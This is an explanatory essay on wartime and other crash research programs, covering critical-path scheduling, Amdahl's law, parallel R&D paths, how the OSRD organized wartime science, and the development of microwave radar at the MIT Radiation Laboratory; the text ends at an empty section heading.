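# The fastest mobilizations of science and what they show about physical limits on speed

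## What crash programs can show about speed limits

A crash program is a research or engineering effort whose backers put speed ahead of cost. Only a handful since 1940 have been very large. During the Second World War the United States and Britain developed microwave radar and learned to make penicillin in bulk, and the United States led the effort that built the atomic bomb. The first hydrogen bomb test followed in 1952 and the first Apollo Moon landing in 1969. In the 1990s a public consortium and a private company, Celera, raced to sequence the human genome. In 2020 several firms, with heavy government backing, produced COVID-19 vaccines in under a year.

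Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put peak spending on both Apollo and the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 percent of US GDP, or about $80 billion a year as a share of the 2020 economy. The Human Genome Project spent the equivalent of about $400 million a year, about one two-hundredth as much.

Crash programs help show how fast science can go, which ordinary research cannot. An ordinary laboratory may be slowed by a small grant, teaching duties and queues for equipment all at once, and an outsider cannot tell which delays more money would have removed. A crash program has nearly all the money it can use, so its remaining delays mostly have other causes. This makes it a rough natural experiment, in which events rather than an investigator change one factor and an observer can see what follows.

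The atomic bomb is the clearest example of the change. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the American program spent about $15 million in its first three years of government support and $1.8 billion in the next three. Its managers knew that time limited them more than money did, so they repeatedly paid for every known route at once. Ord also sees another kind of natural experiment here, since all five major powers of the war tried to build a bomb and got stuck at different points.

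The experiment is rough because a project can lack things other than money. Scientific work made up only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, yet no country could have found many more elite scientists before the war ended, and radar needed some of the same people. A delay in a well-funded program may therefore come from a natural process that nobody can hurry, or from a shortage of trained people, a missing idea or a bad decision. Only the first is a physical limit, and interpreting the cases mostly means telling these causes apart.

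### A small invented project

Suppose a firm that makes ship pumps wants an alloy that seawater will not corrode. One crew takes 20 months to melt and test 300 candidate mixtures. The best mixture then hangs in a harbor for 10 months, because the crew cannot speed up corrosion. If the metal survives, the crew spends 10 more months building a foundry for it. The foundry also needs an electrical transformer, which the supplier delivers eight months after the order.

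Testing the mixtures, hanging the sample and building the foundry must be done in sequence, and together they take 40 months. They form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which sets the project's shortest possible duration. The transformer is not on this path, so the firm could wait 32 months to order it without delaying the project, and a bonus for early delivery would be wasted.

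If the firm has ten times the resources, ten crews get through the mixtures in 2 months, and ten times as many builders finish the foundry in 1 month, on the generous assumption that they never get in each other's way. The sample still hangs in the harbor for 10 months. That is serial time, time in a step that nobody can shorten by adding people or money. With unlimited resources, the other work shrinks to almost nothing and the harbor test becomes the binding constraint, the one input or step that sets the finishing date. Adding more of anything else does not help.

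A mixture can also fail the test. If each has a 40 percent chance of surviving, a firm that hangs one sample at a time needs two and a half tests on average, or 25 months. A firm that hangs five different mixtures side by side has about a 92 percent chance of at least one survivor after 10 months. These are parallel paths, several routes to the same goal pursued at once so that one failure does not delay the whole project. Money cannot shorten the test, but it can pay for testing more mixtures at once, which makes a repeat less likely.

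Engineers formalized this way of looking at a project in the late 1950s, at the chemical company DuPont. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) gave every job a normal duration and a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take however much was spent. A computer then searched for the cheapest way to shorten the whole project. According to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), Kelley and Walker first called the longest chain of jobs the "main chain", and the term "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a parallel effort for the US Navy.

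Kelley and Walker's first full trial of their scheduling method was on a $10 million chemical plant, where only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. The computed schedule would have saved two months at no extra cost and two more for a 1 percent rise in direct cost, but DuPont built the plant on its usual schedule. Kelley and Walker thought a manager without the method would have rushed every job at once and quoted many times that increase. In a later trial at DuPont's Louisville works, the method cut the average maintenance shutdown from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis. A crash program can spend freely without spending on the steps that limit its speed.

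### The speed-up formula

Speed-up is the time a goal would have taken without the crash program, divided by the time it took. A formula for its upper limit comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in typical computer runs were housekeeping that seemed to have to go in sequence, and that even after improvements this would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. His paper contained no equations, but Gustafson (1988) wrote the argument as a formula in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*.

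Let the whole job take one unit of time with the original resources. A share s of that time is serial, and the remaining 1 − s divides perfectly among however many workers there are. If resources grow by a factor N, the job takes s + (1 − s)/N, and so

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

In the pump project the harbor test takes 10 months of 40, so s = 0.25. Ten times the resources give a speed-up of 1 / (0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1, which is most of the possible gain. A hundred times the resources give about 3.9. As resources grow without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/0.25 = 4.

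Real projects usually do worse than the formula because people get in each other's way. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) is the classic account of this problem in software projects. Experienced workers have to stop their own work to train new ones. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 100 people make 4,950. Past some point, adding a worker makes the project take longer.

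Gustafson challenged the formula's assumption that the problem stays the same size. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three problems with serial shares between 0.4 and 0.8 percent on a machine with 1,024 processors. The formula limits the speed-up in these cases to roughly 110 to 200. The group reported more than 1,000 because it had enlarged the problems to suit the machine, and the serial part had hardly grown. Gustafson argued that people use a bigger machine to do more rather than to do the same thing sooner. Research money is often used the same way, to produce more doses or more bombs. The original formula still applies to the date of the first bomb or the first landing, where the goal is fixed.

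Its weakness for explaining history is that s depends on the method used to reach a goal, so the same goal can have a different s under another method. When a questioner asked Kelley and Walker about costs that do not vary smoothly with time, Kelley gave the example of concrete. Ordinary concrete takes a long time to set and a quick-setting mix takes much less, with no option in between. More workers would not shorten the wait, but a different material does. Amdahl granted that engineers had overcome one computing bottleneck after another, although at any given moment it was hard to see how they would get past the next.

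Suppose someone at the pump firm invents a hot salt spray chamber that produces ten months' worth of harbor corrosion in one month. The table shows how many months each step takes.

| Step | One crew | Ten times the resources | Unlimited resources | Ten times the resources and the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing mixtures | 20 | 2 | about 0 | 2 |
| Corrosion test | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Building the foundry | 10 | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
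| Total for these steps | 40 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Waiting for the transformer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Project finished after | 40 | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 3.1 | 4 | 5 |

The invention takes the firm past the ceiling of 4, but not to the 10 that the three main steps alone would allow, because the transformer, which did not hold up the work before, now sets the completion date. Walker made the same point in that discussion, saying that a planner who compresses a schedule adds new critical paths. So a step that held up a program in 1944 shows where the limit lay with the methods of 1944, but does not by itself show whether physics set that limit.

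### How money buys time

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) lists three ways to spend money to save time: adding workers, starting a step before the earlier one has yielded all its information, and pursuing several approaches in parallel. The pump firm could overlap steps by building its foundry while the sample still hung in the harbor. It would lose the foundry if the metal failed and gain up to 10 months if it did not. Some steps in a project have to wait for earlier ones, but others wait only to avoid wasting money, and a program with enough money can start those early.

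The economic study of parallel paths goes back to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel paths pay best when a project seeks a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. In his worked example, as retold by Scherer, an air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise the design needs another 50 months and $100 million.

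Building one prototype leads to a fighter after 58 months and $90 million on average. Building two at once lowers the averages to 50.8 months and $88 million, so the second pays for itself. Five take about 42 months and cost about $104 million. Adding parallel prototypes reduces the delays caused by choosing a bad design, but no number of them brings the average below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option, which is to try up to three prototypes one after another. This costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months.

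### Insight, grind and surface area

The pump firm knew from the first day what it had to do. Researchers often don't, so Ord distinguishes two kinds of work. Steps that need "insight" advance when very talented people make sudden progress, as with a theoretical breakthrough. Steps that need "grind" advance steadily with large amounts of money or less skilled labor. He treats these as two ends of a continuum.

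The discovery of nuclear fission depended on an insight. Physicists had been splitting uranium atoms in the laboratory since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered what was really happening. The idea was simple in retrospect, yet the world's physicists and chemists had missed it for four years. In the formula, a missing insight is serial time of unknown length. Everyone can plan around the harbor test's 10 months, but a missing idea may come next week or in twenty years. This delay is hard to see in a budget because thinking costs little.

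Ord's pair leaves out waiting. Leaving a sample hanging in a harbor takes time, but neither talent nor labor. Waiting is the most interesting kind of step for a study of physical limits, and it appears in nearly every case.

Levin and Maas, who were asking when a state might try to "sprint" to human-level AI, use a different measure, the "surface area" of a problem, which is how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at the same time. Testing 300 mixtures has a larger surface area than a proof in which each idea depends on the one before. They argue that if the US government had put 4 or even 40 percent of GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have said what to spend the money on. This is a thought experiment, but the dates support it, since fission was not discovered until 1938. By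 1942 physicists could name the sub-problems, such as separating the two forms of uranium and shaping the explosives, and the government could fund work on each.

A field gains surface area as its main ideas are worked out. The same budget saves little time before those ideas exist and a great deal afterwards, so a program's speed depends partly on when it starts. Levin and Maas add that quick feedback also matters. If a sub-problem needs long physical tests, the whole project can't finish faster than those tests allow.

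### Weak points in the evidence

There are few cases, and they are not independent. The radar, penicillin and atomic bomb programs were all part of the Second World War effort, and the American government paid for much of the work in nearly all of the cases. A pattern across them may reflect how the American government ran projects in the mid-twentieth century.

Successful programs are also more likely to become famous, so a reader who knows only the famous ones will overestimate what money can do. Levin and Maas name five comparable projects, including the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and all five reached their goals. They mention the Strategic Computing Initiative only in a footnote. The US Defense Department's research agency spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, trying to build something like general machine intelligence, without success.

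The last difficulty is estimating how long the work would have taken without the program. Speed-up is that time divided by the time the program took, and only the program's time is known. Nobody knows when a peacetime world would have built an atomic bomb, so every figure for the years saved depends on an estimate of that date. Ord warns that even a rerun under the same conditions might have gone differently, because chance plays a large part in developing any such technology.

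## How the US Office of Scientific Research and Development organized wartime research, 1940–1945

American work on microwave radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb all went through one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which the government created for the war and closed in 1947. The agency's rules determined how long a scientist with a promising idea waited for money, staff, a field test and a manufacturer. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, the economists Gross and Sampat (2022) reconstructed how OSRD worked, using histories by people who had helped run it. They warn that these insiders had policy aims of their own and may not be fully objective.

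### From a one-page proposal to an agency

On June 12, 1940, as France was falling to Germany, Vannevar Bush brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of civilian scientists to work on weapons. Bush was a former dean of engineering at MIT who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization. The presidents of MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences backed him. On June 27, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), with Bush as chairman and money from the president's discretionary budget. At first, its eight members were its entire staff.

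The NDRC placed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but it could take a device only as far as showing that it was practicable, and it had no medical program. This was a serious gap, because disease had killed more American servicemen than wounds had in nearly every earlier war. On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt put the NDRC inside a larger agency, the OSRD, which could also pay for development. He set up a Committee on Medical Research within the OSRD, under the pharmacologist A. N. Richards. Bush directed the OSRD, and Congress now funded it. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, the NDRC had been running for 17 months.

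### Which delays the rules removed

Research offices can lose a lot of time working on things their users do not want. Bush's organization had Army and Navy representatives on its committees, and each weapons division had military liaison officers. A division's scientists drafted proposals, each with a plan, likely contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, on the spot if the matter was urgent. On the medical side, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than 30 expert committees graded them in consultation with military doctors.

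The committee also decided at the start to pay universities and firms to do the work instead of doing it itself. In the summer of 1940 it surveyed the facilities, staff and current research of American academic institutions, and the list became known in the agency as "the Bible". It preferred contractors who would need the fewest new people and buildings, which avoided much of the delay from hiring and construction. Radar was an exception because its parts had to work together as a system, so the agency paid for a large new laboratory at MIT.

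This type of contract was new, because the government had little experience paying outsiders for research. A contractor agreed to study a problem and report by a set date, and the agency left the method open, so nobody had to write specifications for a device that did not yet exist. The committee could review a project and send a letter of intent within a week, and contractors almost always started work weeks or months before the contract was signed. Most contracts were short, often six months, with an informal understanding that good work would continue.

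Universities and firms also had to be willing to lend their best people. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes how the agency paid for overhead, the general running costs that a project adds to an institution. It first paid universities 50 percent of labor costs and firms 100 percent. Later it used a sliding scale for universities and repaid firms' indirect costs directly. After the war, its accountants reviewed the largest contractors and found that about half had received too much, a tenth had received too little, and the rest had broken even. Flat rates overpaid many institutions, but they avoided negotiations over costs before work began.

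Several firms refused to sign the first contracts, which let the government alone decide who would own an invention. A company could lend its best staff at cost, and the government could then license the result to competitors while refusing the company a license. After long negotiations, the committee wrote a second patent clause, the "long form", which gave the contractor the first right to a patent and the government a permanent free license for military use. Firms could now join without risking their own business, and no patent holder could later hold up military production. The agency kept the original "short form" for medical contracts and for work where it had supplied much of the equipment and staff, such as radar.

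The agency often funded several approaches to the same problem at once, including five ways of making fissile material. Gross and Sampat (2021) argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that overlapping research, which economists often regard as wasteful, is justified in a crisis because spending too much on research then does far less harm than spending too little. Competing approaches can still slow each other down. Drug firms were allegedly reluctant to build plants for natural penicillin because chemists might soon synthesize it and make the plants obsolete.

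The medical committee circulated progress reports and brought investigators together so that laboratories could avoid repeating each other's failures. An office in London exchanged results with the British. Secrecy limited this sharing. Weapons divisions shared only what others needed to know, and from 1940 the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that these orders covered 90 percent of patents in some sensitive fields at the height of the war. Gross found that the orders kept technology out of public view but also impeded later inventions that would have built on it. Divisions also fought over territory, and Bush had to settle at least one dispute by decree.

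The last delay was in getting soldiers to trust a working prototype. One office found manufacturers for test batches, which ranged from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Without expert help, military testers often misused a device or drew the wrong conclusion from a trial. OSRD began sending scientists into the field with its equipment, and they later helped train its users.

### Spending and concentration

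The agency's budget rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third. By mid-1946 it had spent more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. This was less than a third of the cost of the atomic bomb program, by Ord's figures. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,500 contracts, but in a later summary they give a figure of over 2,200 for 1940 to 1945.

The top ten universities received 61.5 percent of the agency's money and the top ten firms 12.5 percent. MIT received 23.1 percent, nearly all for radar, and the California Institute of Technology 16.6 percent, nearly all for rockets. Ten states received almost 94 percent of the weapons money. The agency's leaders expected criticism for concentrating the money this way and accepted it, because spreading the work more evenly would have meant using contractors who were less ready to start.

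The degree of concentration depended on the problem, as Gross and Sampat show in a comparison of four programs.

| Program | Contracts | Value, $ million | Largest contractor and its share | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 183 | 156.9 | MIT, 65% | One line of work, refined in steps |
| Atomic fission, before the Army took over | 100 | 14.4 | University of California, 30% | Several methods at once |
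| Penicillin | 54 | 2.8 | Massachusetts Memorial Hospital, 67% | Natural and synthetic routes at once |
| Malaria | 78 | 4.8 | University of Chicago, 16% | Thousands of compounds at once |

Radar cost more than thirty times as much as the malaria program, mainly because it required engineering complex systems. The OSRD spent most of its penicillin money on clinical testing, while companies and other government bodies paid for the factories.

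### The search for malaria drugs

Malaria was a problem that many laboratories could work on at once. The Allies relied on quinine, an extract of cinchona bark, until Japan seized Java in 1942 and cut off nearly all the American supply. General Douglas MacArthur complained that for every division facing the enemy, he had to count on a second in the hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. German chemists had developed a substitute, atabrine, before the war, but the American version caused discoloration and stomach trouble, so soldiers were reluctant to take it and generals were reluctant to order its use.

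Some of the medical committee's researchers studied whether atabrine's side effects came from the drug itself or from the way American firms made it. They checked its purity, tried different doses and developed new ways to measure its effect. Other laboratories looked for a better drug by making or collecting thousands of compounds, screening them in animals and testing the most promising in humans.

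A board with members from the medical committee, the National Research Council, the Army and the Navy set priorities for the work. A central survey cataloged each compound and sent out reports. The organizers divided the compounds among laboratories to cover the whole field without needless duplication and issued standard test protocols, which made results from different laboratories easier to compare.

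Getting compounds from companies was harder. Firms could submit information to the survey in confidence, and many took part without signing a contract, perhaps because the medical patent terms deterred them. William Mansfield Clark, who led the program, was anxious to protect the firms' interests, while Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure. The dispute lasted throughout the war, but the finished survey covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions.

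The malaria program tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, or about one in 175. One of them, chloroquine, became a major malaria treatment after the war. It came too late for the soldiers because researchers had to overcome production bottlenecks to make enough for trials, and only then could they run the trials.

Soldiers took atabrine, which researchers had found safe and effective by 1943. MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to use it, and by 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply. The date on which troops got protection therefore depended on a general's order and a smaller set of studies of a drug that factories were already making, rather than on the wide search, which extra laboratories could speed up. One historian judged that by 1942 malaria research had moved faster in a year than in the previous ten, but even at that pace a new drug took longer than the war.

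Some of the speed in wartime medicine came from weaker protection of the people in the trials. The medical committee paid for tests on prisoners and people in institutions, which rules now forbid. Gross and Sampat cite the historian David Rothman, who found some of this work ethically questionable even by the looser standards of the time. The review boards that now approve research on people did not yet exist, which also shortened the schedule.

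### How far the model carries over

Gross and Sampat think the OSRD is sometimes a better comparison for large problems than the Manhattan Project, which officials often call for repeating. The OSRD ran dozens of programs for many users at once, while the bomb project had one goal and one customer. But they are cautious about copying the OSRD, because the military bought the agency's products and could change its own practices to suit them. New energy technology has to win over private firms and users around the world, many of whom already own equipment that works.

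Other conditions may not return either. Gross and Sampat note that the American economy was running at full strength, unlike Britain's or Germany's, and that the agency started well before the country entered the war. The research community was small enough for Bush and his colleagues to find the best people easily, though critics such as Senator Harley Kilgore doubted that the agency was using all of the nation's talent. The country was also drafting more than ten million men, so nearly every scientist had a friend or relative in uniform. In his 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, Bush urged caution about carrying wartime methods into peacetime.

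Gross and Sampat concede that, without a counterfactual, nobody can say for certain which features of the agency were essential. They have strong evidence of what the agency did, such as starting work on the basis of a letter of intent, but much weaker evidence of how many months each rule saved, and they don't estimate it.

Gross and Sampat have firmer evidence about the agency's effects after the war. Their *America, Jump-Started* (2023) uses data on all the inventions the agency funded to trace its effect on later American invention. The agency's research produced nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents. Places that had done a lot of this work, including the areas around Boston and what became Silicon Valley, later had more patenting, more high-tech startups and more jobs in those industries, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted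 toward the technologies the agency had funded.

Gross and Sampat conclude that the clusters mostly sustained themselves, as new firms and skilled people settled near those already there. *Crisis Innovation* presents preliminary evidence that the effect was no larger where the government funded more patents after the war, which suggests that continued government spending in the same places does not explain it. These results cover where Americans invented and in which fields, but not how much sooner any wartime device arrived.

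### What good organization could not shorten

By October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, the agency's research had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists. Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, based these figures on a standard directory of scientists. With so few top physicists left to recruit, the agency ranked its projects to allocate scarce people and materials, and radar, fission and penicillin were among the highest. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry because he thought it was more likely to be ready before the war ended.

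The agency also had little time for fundamental research. In most fields it developed what prewar science had already made possible. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, wrote that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The main exception was fission, for which the agency funded fundamental physics because the possible benefit was so large. Where important knowledge was missing, good contracts and rival teams could not guarantee results by a given date. Chemists promised a synthetic penicillin within months but had not produced one by the end of the war.

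Stewart also noted that an idea normally took several years to reach the battlefield, because someone had to develop the device, manufacture it, deliver it and train people to use it. The agency could start some of these steps early and overlap them, but it could not skip any. Even in radar, where the physics was well known before the war, the MIT laboratory was still moving from research to engineering and production in 1943, more than two years after it opened.

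## Microwave radar at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, 1940–1945

Radar finds an object by sending out a short burst of radio waves and timing the echo. The waves travel 328 yards in a millionth of a second, so the echo from a plane 1,000 yards away comes back after about six millionths. The antenna sends the waves out in a beam, and the echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target, which gives the target's direction. A narrow beam gives a more exact direction and can separate two planes flying close together. For an antenna of a given size, the width of the beam is proportional to the wavelength, as the US government explained to the public at the end of the war in the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar* (1945).

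The radar sets that the US Army and Navy had at the time of Pearl Harbor used waves of a meter and a half or longer, and their beams were at best about 10 degrees wide. A one-meter dish using 10-centimeter waves produces a beam as narrow as that of a 15-meter antenna using waves of a meter and a half. An antenna that large can stand on a hill, and Britain's first warning system, Chain Home, used masts 100 meters tall, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original cavity magnetron*. But no airplane could carry a 15-meter antenna.

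British night fighters carried small radar sets that used a wavelength of 1.5 meters and had very wide beams. Part of each beam hit the ground, and the ground echoes drowned out anything farther away than the fighter's own height. A pilot at 5,000 feet could detect a bomber only if it was less than a mile ahead. Flying lower shortened the range further, so pilots had to stay high, which left the enemy free to come in low.

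### The missing tube

Engineers knew the value of shorter waves but could not generate them with enough power. The US Army got microwave echoes from nearby targets in the early 1930s, and the French liner *Normandie* carried a microwave obstacle detector, but the range was always too short. The radar volume of the *Summary Technical Report of the National Defense Research Committee* (1946) describes the two tubes that looked promising in 1939. The klystron, recently invented at Stanford, produced about a watt near 12 centimeters. The split-anode magnetron, which laboratories in many countries had been improving since 1927, had reached 20 watts at 8 centimeters. Practical devices mostly produced about 10 watts, according to the University of Edinburgh (2024), but a useful radar needed pulses of thousands of watts.

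In the fall of 1939 the British started two programs at once. One pushed existing techniques down to wavelengths of 50 centimeters. The other looked for a powerful source at 10 centimeters. It included Marcus Oliphant's group at Birmingham University, which received its contracts that December, according to Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections*. Oliphant's group tried to improve both the klystron and the magnetron.

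John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists in the group, combined the magnetron with the klystron. In a magnetron, a magnetic field makes electrons circle inside a metal cylinder. The klystron used resonant cavities, hollow metal chambers in which waves of one length build up, much as a bottle sounds one note when someone blows across it. Randall and Boot cut a ring of these cavities into the magnetron's metal block and first ran the device on February 21, 1940. The output burned out one car headlamp bulb after another, and the two men had trouble believing that it was microwaves (Burman 2012). The next day they measured the wavelength at 9.8 centimeters and estimated the power at 400 watts. By June, they and the British General Electric Company had a tube that a factory could make and that produced 10,000-watt pulses.

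In *The Cavity Magnetron*, Diprose questions the usual story that the device came "almost out of nowhere", and Burman mentions earlier patents on similar tubes, one of them Russian. The idea may therefore have occurred to several people, but Randall and Boot were the first to turn it into a compact, powerful tube that industry could produce.

Meanwhile the Americans were looking for such a tube. In the summer of 1940 the NDRC formed a committee on microwaves under Alfred Loomis, a New York lawyer who ran a private physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park. The committee surveyed American companies and universities and found no tube that could produce enough power at a wavelength of 10 centimeters. Its best prospect was a tube from California that produced about a kilowatt at 45 centimeters.

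A British mission under Sir Henry Tizard reached Washington in September to trade military secrets. The American Physical Society notes that Britain could not mass-produce the magnetron by itself. Two members of the mission showed a sample to Loomis and his colleagues at Tuxedo Park on the weekend of September 28. The tube was then seven months old, and the committee had spent the last two or three of those months looking for a device that already existed.

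### The first year

After the meeting at Tuxedo Park, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories ran the British magnetron on October 6 and started copying it the next day. The NDRC approved a central laboratory at MIT on October 25, with $455,000 for the first year and a planned staff of 50. A nuclear physics conference brought about 600 physicists to MIT in late October, so recruiters could approach many candidates in a single week. The new group held its first general meeting on November 11 and called itself the Radiation Laboratory, hoping that outsiders would think it did harmless nuclear physics. Bell delivered five magnetrons on November 18, six weeks after it began copying the British one.

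The laboratory had three projects: a 10-centimeter radar for night fighters, a radar to aim antiaircraft guns, and Loran, a radio navigation system. The committee had already ordered the other main parts of the first radar from industry. On December 16, the group, which had a staff of about 35, set deadlines to have a radar working on the roof by January 6 and in a plane by February 1.

The rooftop set picked up echoes from the buildings of Boston on January 4, 1941, two days early. It used one antenna to send and another to receive, which was unsuitable for a plane. With a single antenna, the outgoing pulse burned out the crystal that detected the echoes. On January 10 the group solved this by putting a klystron in front of the crystal as a buffer. For weeks the set detected buildings but no aircraft, and some observers doubted that it ever would. It first detected a plane on February 7,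 and a telephone call with the news cheered a gloomy committee meeting in Washington. The radar first flew on March 10, more than five weeks late. On March 27 the crew tried it over the sea and detected a surfaced submarine at three miles, a use that soon became more important than night fighting.

Most of the research that year went into the parts around the magnetron. The staff made the pulse generator light enough for a plane and found a proper way to protect the crystal, first with a spark gap and then with a British gas-filled tube. General Electric and the electronics company RCA developed the screens they needed, which held an image between sweeps of the beam. The staff also had to invent instruments to test these parts. In the spring they began to use 3-centimeter waves, which allowed smaller antennas but meant replacing the cables with hollow metal pipes and redesigning nearly every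 component. To save time, the physicists usually built a part, tried it on the roof or in the plane, and worked out the theory later.

In the summer a member of the laboratory took a set to England, where tests showed that the American transmitter was much stronger and the British receiver more sensitive. Each side adopted the other's better component. By December the laboratory had nearly 500 people and several production orders, but no microwave set had yet been used in combat.

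### The SCR-584 from idea to Anzio

The antiaircraft radar shows where the time went in developing a single system. A gun crew needs to know a plane's position continuously and precisely. Loomis proposed sweeping the beam in a small cone around the antenna's axis. The echo stays steady if the plane is on the axis, but if the plane is to one side, the echo grows and fades as the beam swings toward it and away. A circuit can turn this variation into a signal that steers the antenna back toward the plane, so the antenna tracks it automatically.

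| Stage | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Project group formed, first automatic tracking | January to late May 1941 | 5 |
| Truck-mounted prototype, shown to the Army | to December 1941 | 6 |
| Army trials and first order | to April 1942 | 4 |
| Engineering for production, first factory set | to July 15, 1943 | 15 |
| Delivery, training and shipping, first combat at Anzio | to early 1944 | 7 |

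The laboratory went from forming a group to having a prototype on a truck in less than a year. In trials, the prototype located objects to within 20 yards in range and less than a sixteenth of a degree in bearing. The radar reached battle almost two years after the Army ordered it, although the factory version differed little from the prototype in its basic design.

The Army caused some of that delay. It revised the set's requirements in December 1942, eight months after placing the order, according to InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), and a month after the first set arrived it was planning to repackage the entire system. Much of the rest arose because the set needed precision gears, motors and a computer link that few factories had ever made. An automobile company built the antenna mounts.

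German jamming had made the Army's older antiaircraft radar nearly useless at Anzio, on the Italian coast, but the SCR-584 could work through it when it arrived. Carl (2004), in *Camp Evans-developed radar key at Anzio, Italy*, gives much of the credit to the Army's own engineers at Fort Monmouth in New Jersey. By June 1944 the Army had about 1,400 sets, which later helped shoot down flying bombs over London.

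A factory could start producing a radar in less than the fifteen months that the SCR-584 took. In February 1942 the Navy chose Philco to build an aircraft radar for finding submarines, and the first production set appeared in late October. Philco relied heavily on the laboratory's staff and equipment from the start, and its engineers designed the set around a lightweight pulse generator that another firm was already preparing to manufacture. The Philco set was simpler than the SCR-584, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that organization caused part of the SCR-584's longer delay.

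### From research to production

At first some of the staff expected to finish the basic research in nine to twelve months and go home. Instead the laboratory grew to 1,700 people by the end of 1942 and 2,700 a year later. Estimates of its peak size in 1945 are 3,500 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the laboratory's successor), almost 3,900 (the American Institute of Physics) and more than 4,000 (Gross and Sampat). Only about a thousand were scientists. Many of the later recruits were young and inexperienced or did no technical work, and managing them took more and more of the senior physicists' time.

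The laboratory had expected to hand working models to manufacturers who would do the rest, but this happened in only a few cases, mostly with Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm. Other firms lacked the experience, and the big radio companies soon had all the war work they could handle. So the laboratory opened an office to find new manufacturers and teach them. A lock maker, for example, learned to make the hollow pipes that carry microwaves. The staff wrote specifications, supplied test equipment and placed small trial orders so that firms could start learning before the military's large orders came.

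By June 1943 factories had delivered nearly 6,000 sets of the laboratory's design and were making more than 2,000 a month. According to the NDRC, every dollar spent on research and development produced a little over ten dollars' worth of equipment.

The laboratory also needed staff to fit radar sets to ships and planes and train their crews, and it opened a British branch in 1943. It estimated that each person in the field kept three to five people busy at home. On an average day in early 1945, fifty officers visited the laboratory, and at times another 150 were there for training or long projects.

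Late airplanes sometimes delayed the radar. In June 1941 the laboratory finished a set for the A-20 attack bomber, but the set did not fly in an A-20 until late September because the modified plane had not arrived. The Army also asked for 15 sets for its new night fighter, the P-61, but production of that plane fell far behind. A larger radar staff could not have shortened either delay.

### The laboratory's own factory

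In late 1941 the NDRC opened a workshop in Cambridge, the Research Construction Company, to build radar sets by the dozen without waiting for industry. That December the Army ordered 50 radars for watching harbors, based on an experimental truck-mounted set beside the main channel into Boston Harbor. The shop installed the first one in June 1942 and finished the order within the year. Five of the sets went with the American troops who landed in North Africa in November. The shop also built 17 submarine-hunting radars between early 1942 and December, most of them for the British.

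The laboratory built some sets itself. After Pearl Harbor, German submarines were sinking ships along the American coast, and the Army wanted radar in patrol planes at once. The staff took parts meant for British night fighters and fitted them into ten old B-18 bombers. The planes began to arrive in February 1942. On April 1, about 17 months after the laboratory opened, one of them found a submarine by radar and attacked it, and the crew believed they had sunk it. No factory-made microwave set was yet in service against submarines.

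Building by hand saved even more time on a large early-warning radar. The laboratory began designing it in 1942 and sent five sets it had built itself to Europe in 1944. Factories did not start producing the model until shortly before the war ended. But the method worked only for small numbers. By August 1945 the laboratory and the workshop had together supplied about $25 million worth of equipment, less than 2 percent of the $1.5 billion in production that Lincoln Laboratory credits to the Radiation Laboratory's designs.

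### A wavelength that the air absorbs

After succeeding with shorter waves at 10 centimeters and then at 3, the laboratory began work in 1942 on waves about a centimeter long. By 1944 the Army and the Navy had both ordered airborne sets. The designers had chosen a wavelength of 1.25 centimeters, but water molecules absorb radio waves strongly near 1.35 centimeters, so the sets lost much of their range in humid air. More money could not change this absorption, and avoiding it meant using a somewhat longer or shorter wavelength and redesigning the parts.

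### What held microwave radar back

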